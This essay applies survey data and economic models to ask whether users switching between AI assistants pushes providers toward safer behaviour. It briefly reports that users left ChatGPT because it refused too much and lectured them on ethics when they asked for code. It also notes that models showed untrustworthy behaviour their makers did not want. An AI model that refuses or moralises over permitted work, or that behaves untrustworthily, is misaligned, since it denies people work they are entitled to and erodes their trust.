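# How user choice among competing AI assistants affects providers' safety behaviour

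## The argument that users can make AI providers safer

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. Several companies compete to sell them, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok). A provider is a company that both trains an assistant and offers it to users. It decides how the assistant behaves by default, when the user has changed no settings, and how much time and money to spend on limiting the harm the assistant might do.

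Users who dislike a provider's safety decisions can try another assistant. Some people in the industry expect this to make assistants safer, much as car buyers who compare crash-test results give manufacturers a reason to build sturdier cars. Others expect competition for users to make providers release products faster and test them less. Much of the disagreement is about what users notice and how much revenue providers lose when users leave.

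### What a departure costs the provider

Sensor Tower, a firm that measures app use, estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4% of the monthly users of AI assistants at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3% (The Nation Thailand, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). User numbers are a poor guide to income, though. *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, 2026) describes a study of mobile apps up to December 2025, which found that Claude then had under 1% of the market but earned more than 40 times as much per user as Gemini.

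Most users pay nothing. Claude has the highest share of paying users among the major assistants, and only about 13% of its users subscribe, according to Sensor Tower data cited by The Nation Thailand. A provider can earn from free users by showing them advertisements. OpenAI has started to do this, and by May 2026 an average of 17% of ChatGPT's daily users saw them. Free users may also subscribe later. Daniel McCarthy, a researcher on the mobile-app study, describes OpenAI's hundreds of millions of free users as "completely undermonetized". When a free user who sees no advertisements leaves, the provider loses a potential customer but saves the computing power used to answer them.

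Subscribers pay a regular fee, so a provider can see the lost revenue within weeks when they cancel. OpenAI said in late 2024 that ChatGPT subscriptions brought in most of its revenue, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business* (2025). OpenAI has since added advertising and a cheaper subscription, so that may have changed.

Firms and software developers often pay by use. The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which published a prospectus for its first public sale of shares on 26 October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay by the number of tokens (small pieces of text) its models process. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, about 250 brought in at least $10 million,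 and the five largest accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Customers who pay by use can leave gradually, sending fewer requests each month without cancelling anything. The provider would lose future growth as well, since the same group of customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to the retention figure in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

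Individual users can be worth more to a provider than the fees they pay. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes them as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home press for it at work. If that is right, Anthropic could also lose some company contracts by angering a few thousand subscribers, though nobody outside the firm can say how many.

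How much losing users hurts a provider also depends on its other businesses. Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, while many of its computing costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the risks in the prospectus. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* points out that Anthropic has no advertising or cloud business to soften a fall in sales. Google has both and earns very little from Gemini directly, so losing the same number of users would hurt it far less.

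### Three kinds of safety behaviour

A provider's safety behaviour is whatever it does to limit harm, and it covers some very different activities.

Users know best how the assistant treats them, including whether it tells them the truth, keeps their secrets and responds with care when they are in distress. About 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). The products also differ in ways that could matter to these people. The same report describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all reliably refused high-risk "how-to" questions about suicide but differed on medium-risk questions, such as the easiest way to buy a firearm in the United States.

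Refusing to help users harm others is a separate matter, because the refusal protects someone who takes no part in the conversation. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual images of a real person made without consent. The user wants the image, but it harms the person depicted. The same applies to help with fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.

The remaining kind consists of the company's decisions about training, testing, release and contracts. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes how the company's refusal to relax its restrictions on military use led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight. Users could not have discovered either decision by chatting with Claude. They learn of such decisions from the news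 or from the company, if at all.

### The five premises

The case for relying on users comes to this:

1. Enough users care about safety for it to affect which assistant they use.
2. They can tell a safer assistant or provider from a less safe one.
3. They can move to the one they prefer.
4. The revenue that a provider loses when they leave exceeds the cost of being safer.
5. What they reward is also what makes the system safer for everyone.

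Therefore user choice will push providers toward safer behaviour.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. If few users care about safety, people will switch over price and ability, and providers will compete on those. If users care but cannot tell which assistant is safer, they will reward the provider with the better reputation, and a provider can build a reputation for less than testing costs. If users can tell but cannot switch, they will keep paying their current provider. If they can switch but bring in less revenue than safety costs, the provider does better to let them go. And if all these conditions are met but users want something that endangers other people, competition will supply it faster.

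The first three premises also compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40% of users care about safety, a quarter of those can judge it, and half of that quarter can easily switch providers. Only 5% of users then put any pressure on the provider. The real shares are probably not independent, since people who care more about safety are more likely to read about it and to try a second assistant. Even so, a large majority in an opinion poll can include only a small group who would cancel.

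A little arithmetic makes the fourth premise more exact. Call a user discerning if he would leave on learning that an assistant or its maker is less safe, and refusal-averse if he would leave because safeguards block or slow what he wants to do. Let *D* be the number of discerning users whom a safeguard keeps and *R* the number of refusal-averse users whom it drives away. Let *m*<sub>D</sub> and *m*<sub>R</sub> be what the provider earns from one user of each sort after the cost of serving him, and let *C* be the cost of the safeguard, including any delay. The safeguard pays for itself when

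*D* × *m*<sub>D</sub> > *C* + *R* × *m*<sub>R</sub>.

Leaving aside the cost of serving customers, a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and drives nobody away would pay for itself if it kept about 208,000 subscribers at $20 a month, 500 business customers at $100,000 a year, or five at $10 million a year. Whether a safeguard pays for itself therefore depends heavily on which users are discerning, and a provider has reason to respond to a few large buyers before many small ones.

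Delaying a release for safety testing can cost a provider a great deal of revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so extra months of testing would hold back the products that earn the most. Market growth also weakens the threat of users leaving. The mobile-app study found that every major model launch coincided with growth in the whole market, with little sign that one company gained users at another's expense, according to the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business. A provider in such a market can lose discerning users and still gain users overall. The researchers do not expect that to last once growth slows.

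The strength of the premises also depends on the kind of safety behaviour. The fifth premise is fairly secure for conduct toward the user, because the person who chooses the assistant is also the one who benefits, though flattery is an exception. It is much weaker for refusals that protect somebody else. For decisions inside the company, the second premise is already doubtful.

The argument works even if no users leave, as long as the provider expects them to. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, which suggests that its managers believe at least some of the argument's premises. But a prospectus lists nearly everything that could go wrong, so this is weak evidence of how much weight they give to users in particular.

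### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how customers discipline a company. It describes two ways managers learn that their product has got worse. Customers may stop buying it, which Hirschman calls exit, or they may stay and complain to the company or to anyone who will listen, which he calls voice.

Exit reduces a provider's revenue, but a cancelled subscription looks the same to OpenAI whether the user objected to a contract, found a cheaper rival or lost interest. Users who exercise voice give their reasons, but managers can ignore them if they believe those users will never leave. Hirschman thought exit could repair a company only if it had a mixture of alert customers, whose departure gives the warning, and inert ones, whose continued payments give it time to recover.

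Hirschman also argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave when it falls, because they suffer most from the decline. They would have been the most persistent complainers, so the company loses their complaints as well as their money. His example was the Nigerian railway. Shippers who might have fought for better service moved their goods to trucks, and the railway, supported by public money, remained as bad as before. Revenue from Google's other businesses, or investors' capital at a younger company, could similarly cushion an AI provider against losing users. If careful users all move to one provider, they may be safer themselves while the defaults at the company they left get no better for the people who remain.

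Hirschman also saw that when competing products share a defect, unhappy customers can switch between companies without reducing any company's sales. This may be true of some faults in AI assistants. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both struggling with untrustworthy behaviour in their models that neither company wanted.

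Hirschman suspected that where leaving is easy, people lose the habit of complaining. Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, showed that in theory competition could either raise or lower the number of complaints. They then examined complaints about local telephone service over time and found considerable support for Hirschman's conjecture. The result may not fully apply to AI assistants, because telephone customers can tell when the line is dead, while most users know less about an assistant's safeguards.

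User complaints can bring quick fixes when the fault is obvious. *Don't rely on a race to the top* describes a chief executive who responded to upset customers on a Sunday by promising "we are working on fixes asap, some today". According to the essay, once one company finds a fix, its competitor comes under more pressure to find one too.

### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic has popularised the hopeful view under the name "race to the top". In this view, a company shows that it can put safety first and still be among the leaders, safety becomes a reason to choose its product, and its rivals have to follow. A co-founder of Anthropic has described starting such a race as core to the company's mission. Customers might drive the race, but so might regulators, who could raise their demands once one company has shown what is possible, and researchers, who might prefer to work for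 the safer employer. It could therefore happen with little influence from users.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, puts more weight on buyers. "No one says 'we want a less safe product,'" she argues in remarks quoted in a short Briefly news digest, *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. The digest compares Anthropic's reports on its models' limits, and on the tricks that defeat their safeguards, to published crash tests. It also reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude. A company with a reputation for safety can therefore attract many customers, but they may have chosen Claude for other reasons, such as its skill at writing code. Many people also ask for a product that refuses less, though hardly anyone asks for a less safe one.

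Bengio and colleagues argue the opposite, that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor, and that its own customers may never give it a reason to wait because many harms fall on third parties. Anthropic concedes part of this in a warning to investors, quoted by Yeni Şafak, that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not ...". According to the website The State of AI, a recruit named Coxon, who had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, called the work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving.

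Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it does not expect customers to reward it for going slower. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, citing an Axios story, reports that the company has rewritten its safety pledge and said that it will race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company will accept outside evaluators on its own, but anything further has to cover the whole industry. If Anthropic expected customers to reward a slowdown, it would have less need to wait for its rivals.

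Supporters of the race to the top can answer that rivals have copied some of Anthropic's methods. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. But Dubach objects that similar frameworks do not prove that Anthropic caused them, because all the companies faced the same pressure from regulators. Even if Anthropic set the example, its rivals may have followed it to please governments or to keep their staff. A provider that changed its safety behaviour after users left, with no law or regulator about to require the change, would be better evidence of users' power.

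## What users say they want and what they will pay for

Pollsters ask people whether they worry about AI, economists have them choose between hypothetical products at different prices, and market analysts count the users who leave a provider. The results differ widely. Most people say they are worried, and they value particular protections at a few dollars a month, but fewer than one in five users say they have ever paid for better privacy.

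### What people tell pollsters

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. About two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. Roughly seven in ten expected it to make their personal information less secure, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. Even so, about half used chatbots, a much larger share than in 2024.

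This kind of worry is about the whole industry, and someone who distrusts every AI company equally has no reason to switch from one to another. People may also want protections that they cannot buy individually. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), US voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The institute is an advocacy group, so its questions may have favoured that answer. But a voter can want the rule and still refuse to pay more for an assistant whose maker submits to review, because his choice of assistant will not protect him if another company's model helps a criminal attack his bank.

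Some of the most worried people are not customers, so providers have no revenue from them to lose. Adults who never use chatbots most often give lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. According to the Pew Research Center, only 5% of them think it very likely that they will start within a year, and 67% think it unlikely.

MediaPost's *Consumers Turn To AI For Advice, Less For Management* reports on a survey of about 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who considered trust one of the most important factors in staying with a chatbot. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say so, and researchers can only learn how much people value trust by making them give something up for it.

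### Zou's survey of assistant users

The most detailed attempt to do this is *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) by Jennifer Zou, a researcher at the company Profound. Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults in June 2026 through Prolific, an online panel of research participants. All had used an AI assistant in the past month.

People who join such panels are not typical of AI users, so Zou gave more weight to answers from groups that were underrepresented in the sample. Zou based the weights on an estimate of the US user population, which combined census data with Pew's figures on how AI use varies with age and education. The weighting moved the main results by only 0.6 percentage points on average.

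Weighting by age and education cannot remove every difference between panel members and other users. In the sample, 23% of Claude's users paid for it themselves, compared with about 13% who subscribed in the Sensor Tower data. The two figures may cover different populations, but the panel may also have a larger share of enthusiasts than the market does.

ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users, Gemini for 25%, Claude for 7%, Microsoft's Copilot for 4% and Grok for just under 2%. The shares depended heavily on the task. Among people who used AI for coding, Claude was the main assistant for 33% and ChatGPT for 39%.

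Zou also asked respondents to rank the providers they trusted most. Among those who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher, and 66% put it above Gemini. 60% put ChatGPT above Gemini. Claude has 7% of the market, far less than it would have if trust alone decided which assistant people used.

Users and non-users gave sharply different ratings. Of the people who had heard of Claude but did not use it, 41% placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users. For ChatGPT, the figures were 54% of non-users and about 78% of users. Gemini's rating among non-users was 60%.

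Zou concludes that a challenger has to earn trust through use, while ChatGPT and Gemini benefit from well-known names. But people who already trust Claude may be the ones who try it, which would produce the same gap even if using it didn't change their trust. Zou acknowledges that a single survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations. ChatGPT's own 24-point gap suggests that people tend to trust whatever assistant they use. They may also trust an assistant because it gives good answers, in which case a provider can win trust by making its model more capable without changing its safeguards.

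### The price of privacy

Zou ran a choice experiment to estimate how much people would pay for privacy. Each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. Each choice concerned a task for which the respondent really used AI. The plans differed in monthly price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

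Zou varied the price and the three practices independently, which makes it possible to tell their effects apart. The analysis gives each plan a score:

*U* = *b*<sub>R</sub> × Review + *b*<sub>T</sub> × Training + *b*<sub>A</sub> × Ads + *b*<sub>P</sub> × Price + *e*

Review, Training and Ads record whether the plan includes each practice, and *e* covers everything else that affects the choice. If *V* is the score without *e*, the chance that a respondent picks the first plan over the second is exp(*V*<sub>1</sub>) / (exp(*V*<sub>1</sub>) + exp(*V*<sub>2</sub>)). The coefficients (the *b*s) are the values that best fit respondents' choices. Dividing *b*<sub>R</sub> by *b*<sub>P</sub> gives the rise in monthly price that would put respondents off as much as human review does.

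| Feature of the plan | Average value per month | Value in non-sensitive tasks | Value in highly sensitive tasks | Choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | about the same | about the same | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 | 16% |
| Price | n/a | n/a | n/a | 38% |

Respondents minded training least, although it has received most of the public attention. The most concerned users valued avoiding human review at more than $15 a month and avoiding training at nearly $7.

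These figures probably overstate what a provider could charge. Respondents spent no money, and the plans differed only in price and how they handled data. Real customers also compare how well the assistants write or code, and may never read the privacy terms. Zou left out the answers of people who chose neither plan, so the estimates describe how buyers choose between plans and provide little evidence about who would give up an assistant altogether.

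In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 US users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a randomly drawn sum between $1 and $500. Half would have accepted about $11. Taken literally, Zou's estimate therefore implies that keeping human readers out of one's conversations is worth about as much as a typical user's access to all chatbots. The two studies use different methods, and this comparison sets an average against a median. But people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which makes the match harder to believe. Zou treats the dollar figures as relative values, and they are more useful for ranking the three practices than for setting a price.

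### Knowledge and concern

More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations. Around 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

Zou then counted how many of five protective measures each person had used, such as temporary chats or deleting the history. People who knew their assistant's training policy had used 0.34 more measures than those who did not, after adjusting for age, education, income and other differences. Each extra point of concern, on a scale from one to five, was associated with 0.17 more measures. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information, not because they are indifferent.

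The figures support a weaker conclusion. Zou measured knowledge as yes or no and concern on a five-point scale, so a two-point rise in concern is associated with about as many extra protective measures as knowing the policy. Some people may also learn the policy by taking protective measures, since someone who opens the privacy settings to delete old chats may see there that the company trains on them. Together, the factors Zou considered explain only 18% of the variation in what people do.

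DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* also reports that 53% of people did not know, or were not sure, that companies use conversations for training. Once they knew, 58% were uncomfortable with it. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and has an interest in such results, but the 53% figure is close to Zou's.

Even users who know about a risk often do little about it. In F-Secure's *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026), 89.5% of respondents accepted at least some responsibility for checking what a chatbot told them, yet 70.1% checked only sometimes, rarely or never. F-Secure also has a commercial interest here, since it sells security software.

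### Accuracy, safeguards and testing

Privacy is the only safety feature for which researchers have reliably measured how much users will pay. They have no reliable estimates for an assistant's refusal of dangerous requests, its care with users in distress, independent testing, or a provider's past record.

Accuracy is the closest thing to safety that users say they will pay for, and most of the evidence for this is medical. *Women's Preferences and Willingness to Pay for AI Chatbots in Women's Health* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 957 women at a hospital in Hebei, China. The women would pay about 9.9 yuan ($1.40) a month more for a chatbot that was always right than for one that was right 60% of the time. They valued answers that were very easy to understand almost as highly. The highest fee on offer was only 20 yuan, and the survey ended in February 2023,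 when ChatGPT was less than three months old.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies*, a review of 27 studies, found similarly small sums. Participants would pay between $0.08 and $0.26 for each extra percentage point of diagnostic accuracy. They would pay least for ethical features and the way a system presented its results. In education, *Choosing the Future of Learning* describes an experiment in which 1,705 people chose between study tools that differed in nine ways. Accuracy and what other people thought of using the tool mattered most.

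However, demand for accuracy is a poor measure of demand for safety. Users want correct answers to get their work done, and a provider can satisfy them with a more capable model, which could also give a fraudster more accurate help.

At least one choice experiment has included independent testing. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), respondents chose between AI hiring systems that differed in error rate and in whether they had an independent audit for bias. Job applicants do not pay for the system that evaluates them, so the experiment cannot put a dollar value on their preference for an audit.

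The missing experiments would not be hard to run. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes a suitable method that uses real money. Participants bid for the use of an AI tool, a computer draws a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much gets the tool at that price. Participants have a reason to bid what the tool is worth to them, because bidding less can only make them miss a good deal. Lee and Yang (2026) have registered a choice experiment, *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, with about 5,000 US adults. It varies price, performance and the type of provider, including a public one. It could show whether people pay for a provider they trust, though it does not test safety records directly.

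### Age, task and country

Whether older people worry more about AI depends on the question. The AI Policy Institute found that concern about AI rose from 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% of those aged 65 and over. Yet Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm them and society. In Zou's survey, concern about data hardly varied with age, but knowledge of training policies fell by half from the youngest users to the oldest, and older users had taken fewer protective steps. If providers respond only to users who act, older users will influence them less than opinion polls would suggest.

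The task makes a larger difference to what people will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents that act on a person's behalf, found that people would pay a median of $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. Zou found that people value privacy most in sensitive tasks. Together, these results suggest that demand for protection may be strongest where users bring in the least money. A provider that handled emotional conversations carelessly might lose many users without losing much revenue.

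In the same survey, people who trusted AI more were more likely to pay something each month, but among those willing to pay, people with greater trust did not offer significantly larger sums. A reputation for safety might therefore help a provider turn free users into subscribers without allowing it to charge them more.

There is little evidence from outside the United States. It made no significant difference to the women in Hebei whether the chatbot collected their questions and answers, but they differed from Zou's respondents in too many ways to allow a comparison between countries. Benedetti and Blasco (2026) have registered a better test, *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students?*, in which they planned to offer 2,310 students in six European countries subscriptions that differ in price, accuracy and privacy. The May 2026 registration contains no results.

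### Why people's actions differ from their answers

The privacy paradox is economists' term for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. In field experiments, many shoppers refused to pay a modest premium for more privacy. People also tend to demand a large sum to reveal a sensitive fact but will not pay a small sum to protect it.

An experiment with real stakes shows that people will pay for privacy when they don't know exactly how likely a data leak is. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 participants an AI shopping assistant that raised their earnings but needed their personal data, which might leak to a seller's pricing algorithm and cost them money later. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the AI, the same share as when an ordinary lottery carried the same possible loss. When they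 knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, the threat of a leak deterred significantly more of them.

Participants then bid for a label that would identify safe AI systems with certainty. The financially optimal bid was 15 in the experiment's units. On average, participants who had used the AI bid 17.7, and those who had not used it bid 13.6. These bids are generous, but the label was always right and the loss from a leak came within minutes. Outside the laboratory, labels can be wrong and a leak may do no visible harm for years.

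The participants whose data leaked were also much more likely to use the AI in the next round. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may become resigned to leaks. But only those who had chosen the AI could have their data leaked, so the result may partly reflect that they liked it from the start.

Opinions, experimental choices and real behaviour diverge because each requires more of a person than the one before. People can state an opinion without giving anything up. In a choice experiment, they must consider a price, but they know exactly what they are getting and only have to tick a box. Real users have to learn how a provider behaves, find a better one, and accept whatever is worse about the new one.

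Counts of people leaving can also exaggerate concern about safety, because people leave for other reasons. EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* cites a YouGov survey of recent AI users in which the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while the share who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8. Zou's respondents trusted Gemini less than ChatGPT, so trust probably doesn't explain Gemini's gains.

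The same goes for the movement to Claude in early 2026. Built In's *Why Are Millions of Users Leaving ChatGPT for Claude?* reports Anthropic's statement that its paid subscribers had more than doubled that year. Some people who left ChatGPT objected to government use of OpenAI's tools, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. Others complained that ChatGPT had become long-winded and too cautious, and that it lectured them about ethics when they asked for code. A company that wanted the second group back would loosen its safeguards.

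Many AI enthusiasts may dislike refusals. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 people, recruited mainly from online technology communities, and found that their most common frustrations were false answers and content filtering. Grok's content policy attracted users. The sample is weak evidence about the general public, but it includes many of the people most likely to try a new assistant.

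### Mild and strong preferences

The average value users place on a protection does not show how many would switch providers to get it. Suppose ten users each value a protection at $11 a month, and the only rival offering it is worth $20 a month less to them in other ways. All ten stay. If instead eight place no value on the protection and two value it at $55 a month, the average is still $11, but those two leave. Zou's analysis gives a single average for each group of users or tasks, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

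Zappi's *Consumers open to AI ads, but trust and personalization risks remain* reports that 60% of free users would keep using their assistant if it showed advertisements, 17% would pay for a version without them, and 17% would switch to a rival. A provider might welcome the users who would pay, because they would bring in subscription revenue. Users' willingness to pay for a protection can therefore give a provider a reason to sell it as an extra and leave the default as it is.

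Some preferences about safety may be so weak that they change with the order of the options. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked 1,789 US adults to choose between pairs of values, including safety, helpfulness and honesty. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders. After exclusions, people gave the same answer both times for only 79% of pairs on average. They also took longer over the pairs on which they changed their answers, which the researchers interpret as a sign of indifference rather than carelessness.

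A mild preference for safety can still determine which assistant a user chooses when the user otherwise likes two equally. Such ties may be common, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued their access to AI. But a user who switches to a slightly safer assistant can switch back just as easily when the first company cuts its price or releases a better model.

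## When a minority of careful users protects everyone else

Users disagree about how much safety is worth, but most users of an assistant get the same default safeguards, whether they would cancel if one were weakened or never notice. Economists have long studied how companies choose a single level of quality for customers who value it differently. In their models, a few demanding customers can sometimes improve a product for everyone, but a company can often undo this by serving those customers separately.

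### The marginal user

Spence's *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975) argues that prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to customers who would buy anyway. A company that charges everyone the same price can raise it only as far as its marginal customers, those closest to leaving, will accept.

When a provider makes its assistant slightly safer, it can keep the same number of subscribers while raising the price by what the improvement is worth to the marginal subscriber, who was only just willing to pay the old price. Its revenue rises by that amount times the number of subscribers. The total benefit to users is the number of subscribers times what the improvement is worth to the average subscriber. The provider therefore invests too little in safety when marginal subscribers value it less than the average subscriber does, and too much when they value it more.

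A hypothetical example with four subscribers shows how large the difference can be. Safeguard A is worth $4 a month to each of the three keenest subscribers and nothing to the fourth. Safeguard B is worth $4 a month to the fourth subscriber and nothing to the other three.

| | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that each subscriber would pay | $26, $24, $22, $20 | $30, $28, $26, $20 | $26, $24, $22, $24 |
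| Provider's most profitable price | $20 | $20 | $22 |
| Provider's revenue | $80 | $80 | $88 |
| Total benefit to users, before any price rise | n/a | $12 | $4 |

With safeguard A, the provider could charge $26, but it would lose the fourth subscriber and earn only $78. If each safeguard cost $6 a month to run, the provider would adopt B and reject A, although its users value A three times as much as B.

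A regulator needs averages such as Zou's $11.20 a month for avoiding human review, but Spence thought regulators would struggle to find them. A provider has more reason to consider what the safeguard is worth to users who might soon cancel. A worried user who depends on ChatGPT for work may therefore influence OpenAI less than a casual user who would be just as happy with Gemini.

Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, found a similar bias in platforms whose users benefit from one another's presence. A profit-maximising platform considers those benefits only for marginal users. Amir, Gama and Maret (2019), in *Environmental Quality and Monopoly Pricing*, used Spence's approach to study how clean a monopolist makes its product. This is a closer parallel to refusals that protect third parties. When a fraudster uses an AI assistant, the victim isn't the customer, so the victim's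 safety affects the provider's revenue only if marginal users care about it.

### Informed and uninformed buyers

Spence assumes that customers can see how good the product is. *Bargains and Ripoffs* (Stiglitz and Salop, 1977) instead describes a market in which only some buyers can compare offers. Informed buyers know what every store charges and always go to a cheap one, while uninformed buyers pick a store at random. If enough buyers are informed, expensive stores lose too many sales to survive, and the uninformed pay the low price too. With fewer informed buyers, some stores can charge more and survive on sales to the uninformed.

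Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, reviews the models that followed. He calls it a search externality when informed buyers get a better deal for the rest. His main example comes from Varian (1980), in *A Model of Sales*, where stores keep changing their prices so that rivals cannot reliably undercut them. Let σ be the share of informed buyers, *n* the number of stores, *F*(*p*) the chance that a given rival charges less than *p*, and π(*p*) the profit from charging *p* if every buyer came to one store. In equilibrium, every price that the stores use satisfies

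[σ(1 − *F*(*p*))<sup>*n*−1</sup> + (1 − σ)/*n*] × π(*p*) = [(1 − σ)/*n*] × π(*p*<sub>M</sub>),

where *p*<sub>M</sub> is the price a monopolist would charge. On the left, a store charging *p* sells to its share of the uninformed and also wins the informed if all its rivals charge more. On the right, it gives up on the informed and charges its share of the uninformed the monopoly price. The two sides must be equal, or stores would abandon the less profitable strategy.

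The stores' combined profit is (1 − σ) × π(*p*<sub>M</sub>), where σ is the share of buyers who are informed. If 40% of buyers are informed, the industry earns 60% of what a monopolist would. Informed and uninformed buyers both pay less as σ rises.

However, as more stores compete in this model, informed buyers pay less and uninformed buyers pay more, because each store has a smaller chance of winning the informed buyers and concentrates on the others. The industry's total profit stays the same. In a model of intermediaries who recommend products, Foucart also finds that a more concentrated market can protect uninformed buyers. A new AI provider might likewise help mostly users who compare assistants.

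Informed buyers also benefit other people without being paid for it. In Armstrong's example, buyers can learn a product's price at two stores at a cost of 5% of its value. About 95% do so, and the average buyer spends about 10% of the product's value, including that cost. If a regulator then caps prices at 25% of the value, learning both prices is no longer worth the cost. Everyone stops, both stores charge the maximum, and average spending rises to 25%.

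A legal minimum for AI safety could have a similar effect if users stopped checking whether a provider did more than the law required. But this is one example with chosen numbers, and a strict minimum would protect people even if nobody checked.

### When hidden quality is at stake

Safety is harder to compare than price. Armstrong also studies companies that sell a basic product and an extra that buyers may overlook at first, such as a printer and its ink. He says the results largely apply when only some buyers can judge quality, with high quality corresponding to a low price for the extra.

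In one version of the model, two companies must offer the same terms to all their customers, and uninformed buyers ignore the extra until they have bought the basic product. With simple assumptions about demand, the price of the extra is (1 − σ)/(2 − σ), where σ is the share of buyers who are informed. The price falls from 0.50 when nobody is informed to 0.33 when half the buyers are, and to zero when all are. Because everyone receives the same terms, uninformed buyers are as well protected as informed ones.

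The result changes if uninformed buyers, who can't see the price of the extra, suspect that a company with an unusually cheap basic product will recover the money later. Price cuts then attract fewer customers, so the companies compete less hard. In Armstrong's example, the total price, after subtracting what buyers gain from the extra, rises from 0.625 when nobody is informed to 0.71 when half are, then falls to 0.50 when everyone is. A modest increase in the number of informed buyers can therefore leave everyone worse off.

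Uninformed buyers can also subsidise informed ones, which Armstrong calls a ripoff externality. Suppose a product costs *C* to supply, and the seller can trick uninformed buyers into paying an extra *R*. If competition removes all profit, the advertised price is

*P* = *C* − (1 − σ)*R*.

With *C* = $20, *R* = $10 and 60% of buyers informed, the advertised price is $16. Informed buyers pay that and avoid the trap, while the others pay $26. Informed buyers benefit from the others' ignorance, and Armstrong points out that this gives them a reason to lobby against rules that would end the practice.

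A setting that lets users opt out of training could create the same conflict. Users who know their assistant's training policy, a minority in Zou's survey, can opt out and still benefit from a model that improves with everyone else's conversations. They are the people best placed to object to training by default, but because they can avoid it with a few clicks, they have less reason to threaten to leave.

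### How large the minority has to be

A simple example shows when a minority of users can make a safe default more profitable than an unsafe one. Suppose each user is worth 10 to a provider after the ordinary costs of serving them, and a safe default costs 1 per user. A share *s* of users is discerning and would leave a provider whose default is unsafe, while another share *t* is refusal-averse and would leave one whose default is safe. The rest stay either way.

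For each original user, the provider earns

- 10(1 − *s*) with the unsafe default, and
- 9(1 − *t*) with the safe default.

The safe default is therefore more profitable when

*s* > 0.1 + 0.9*t*.

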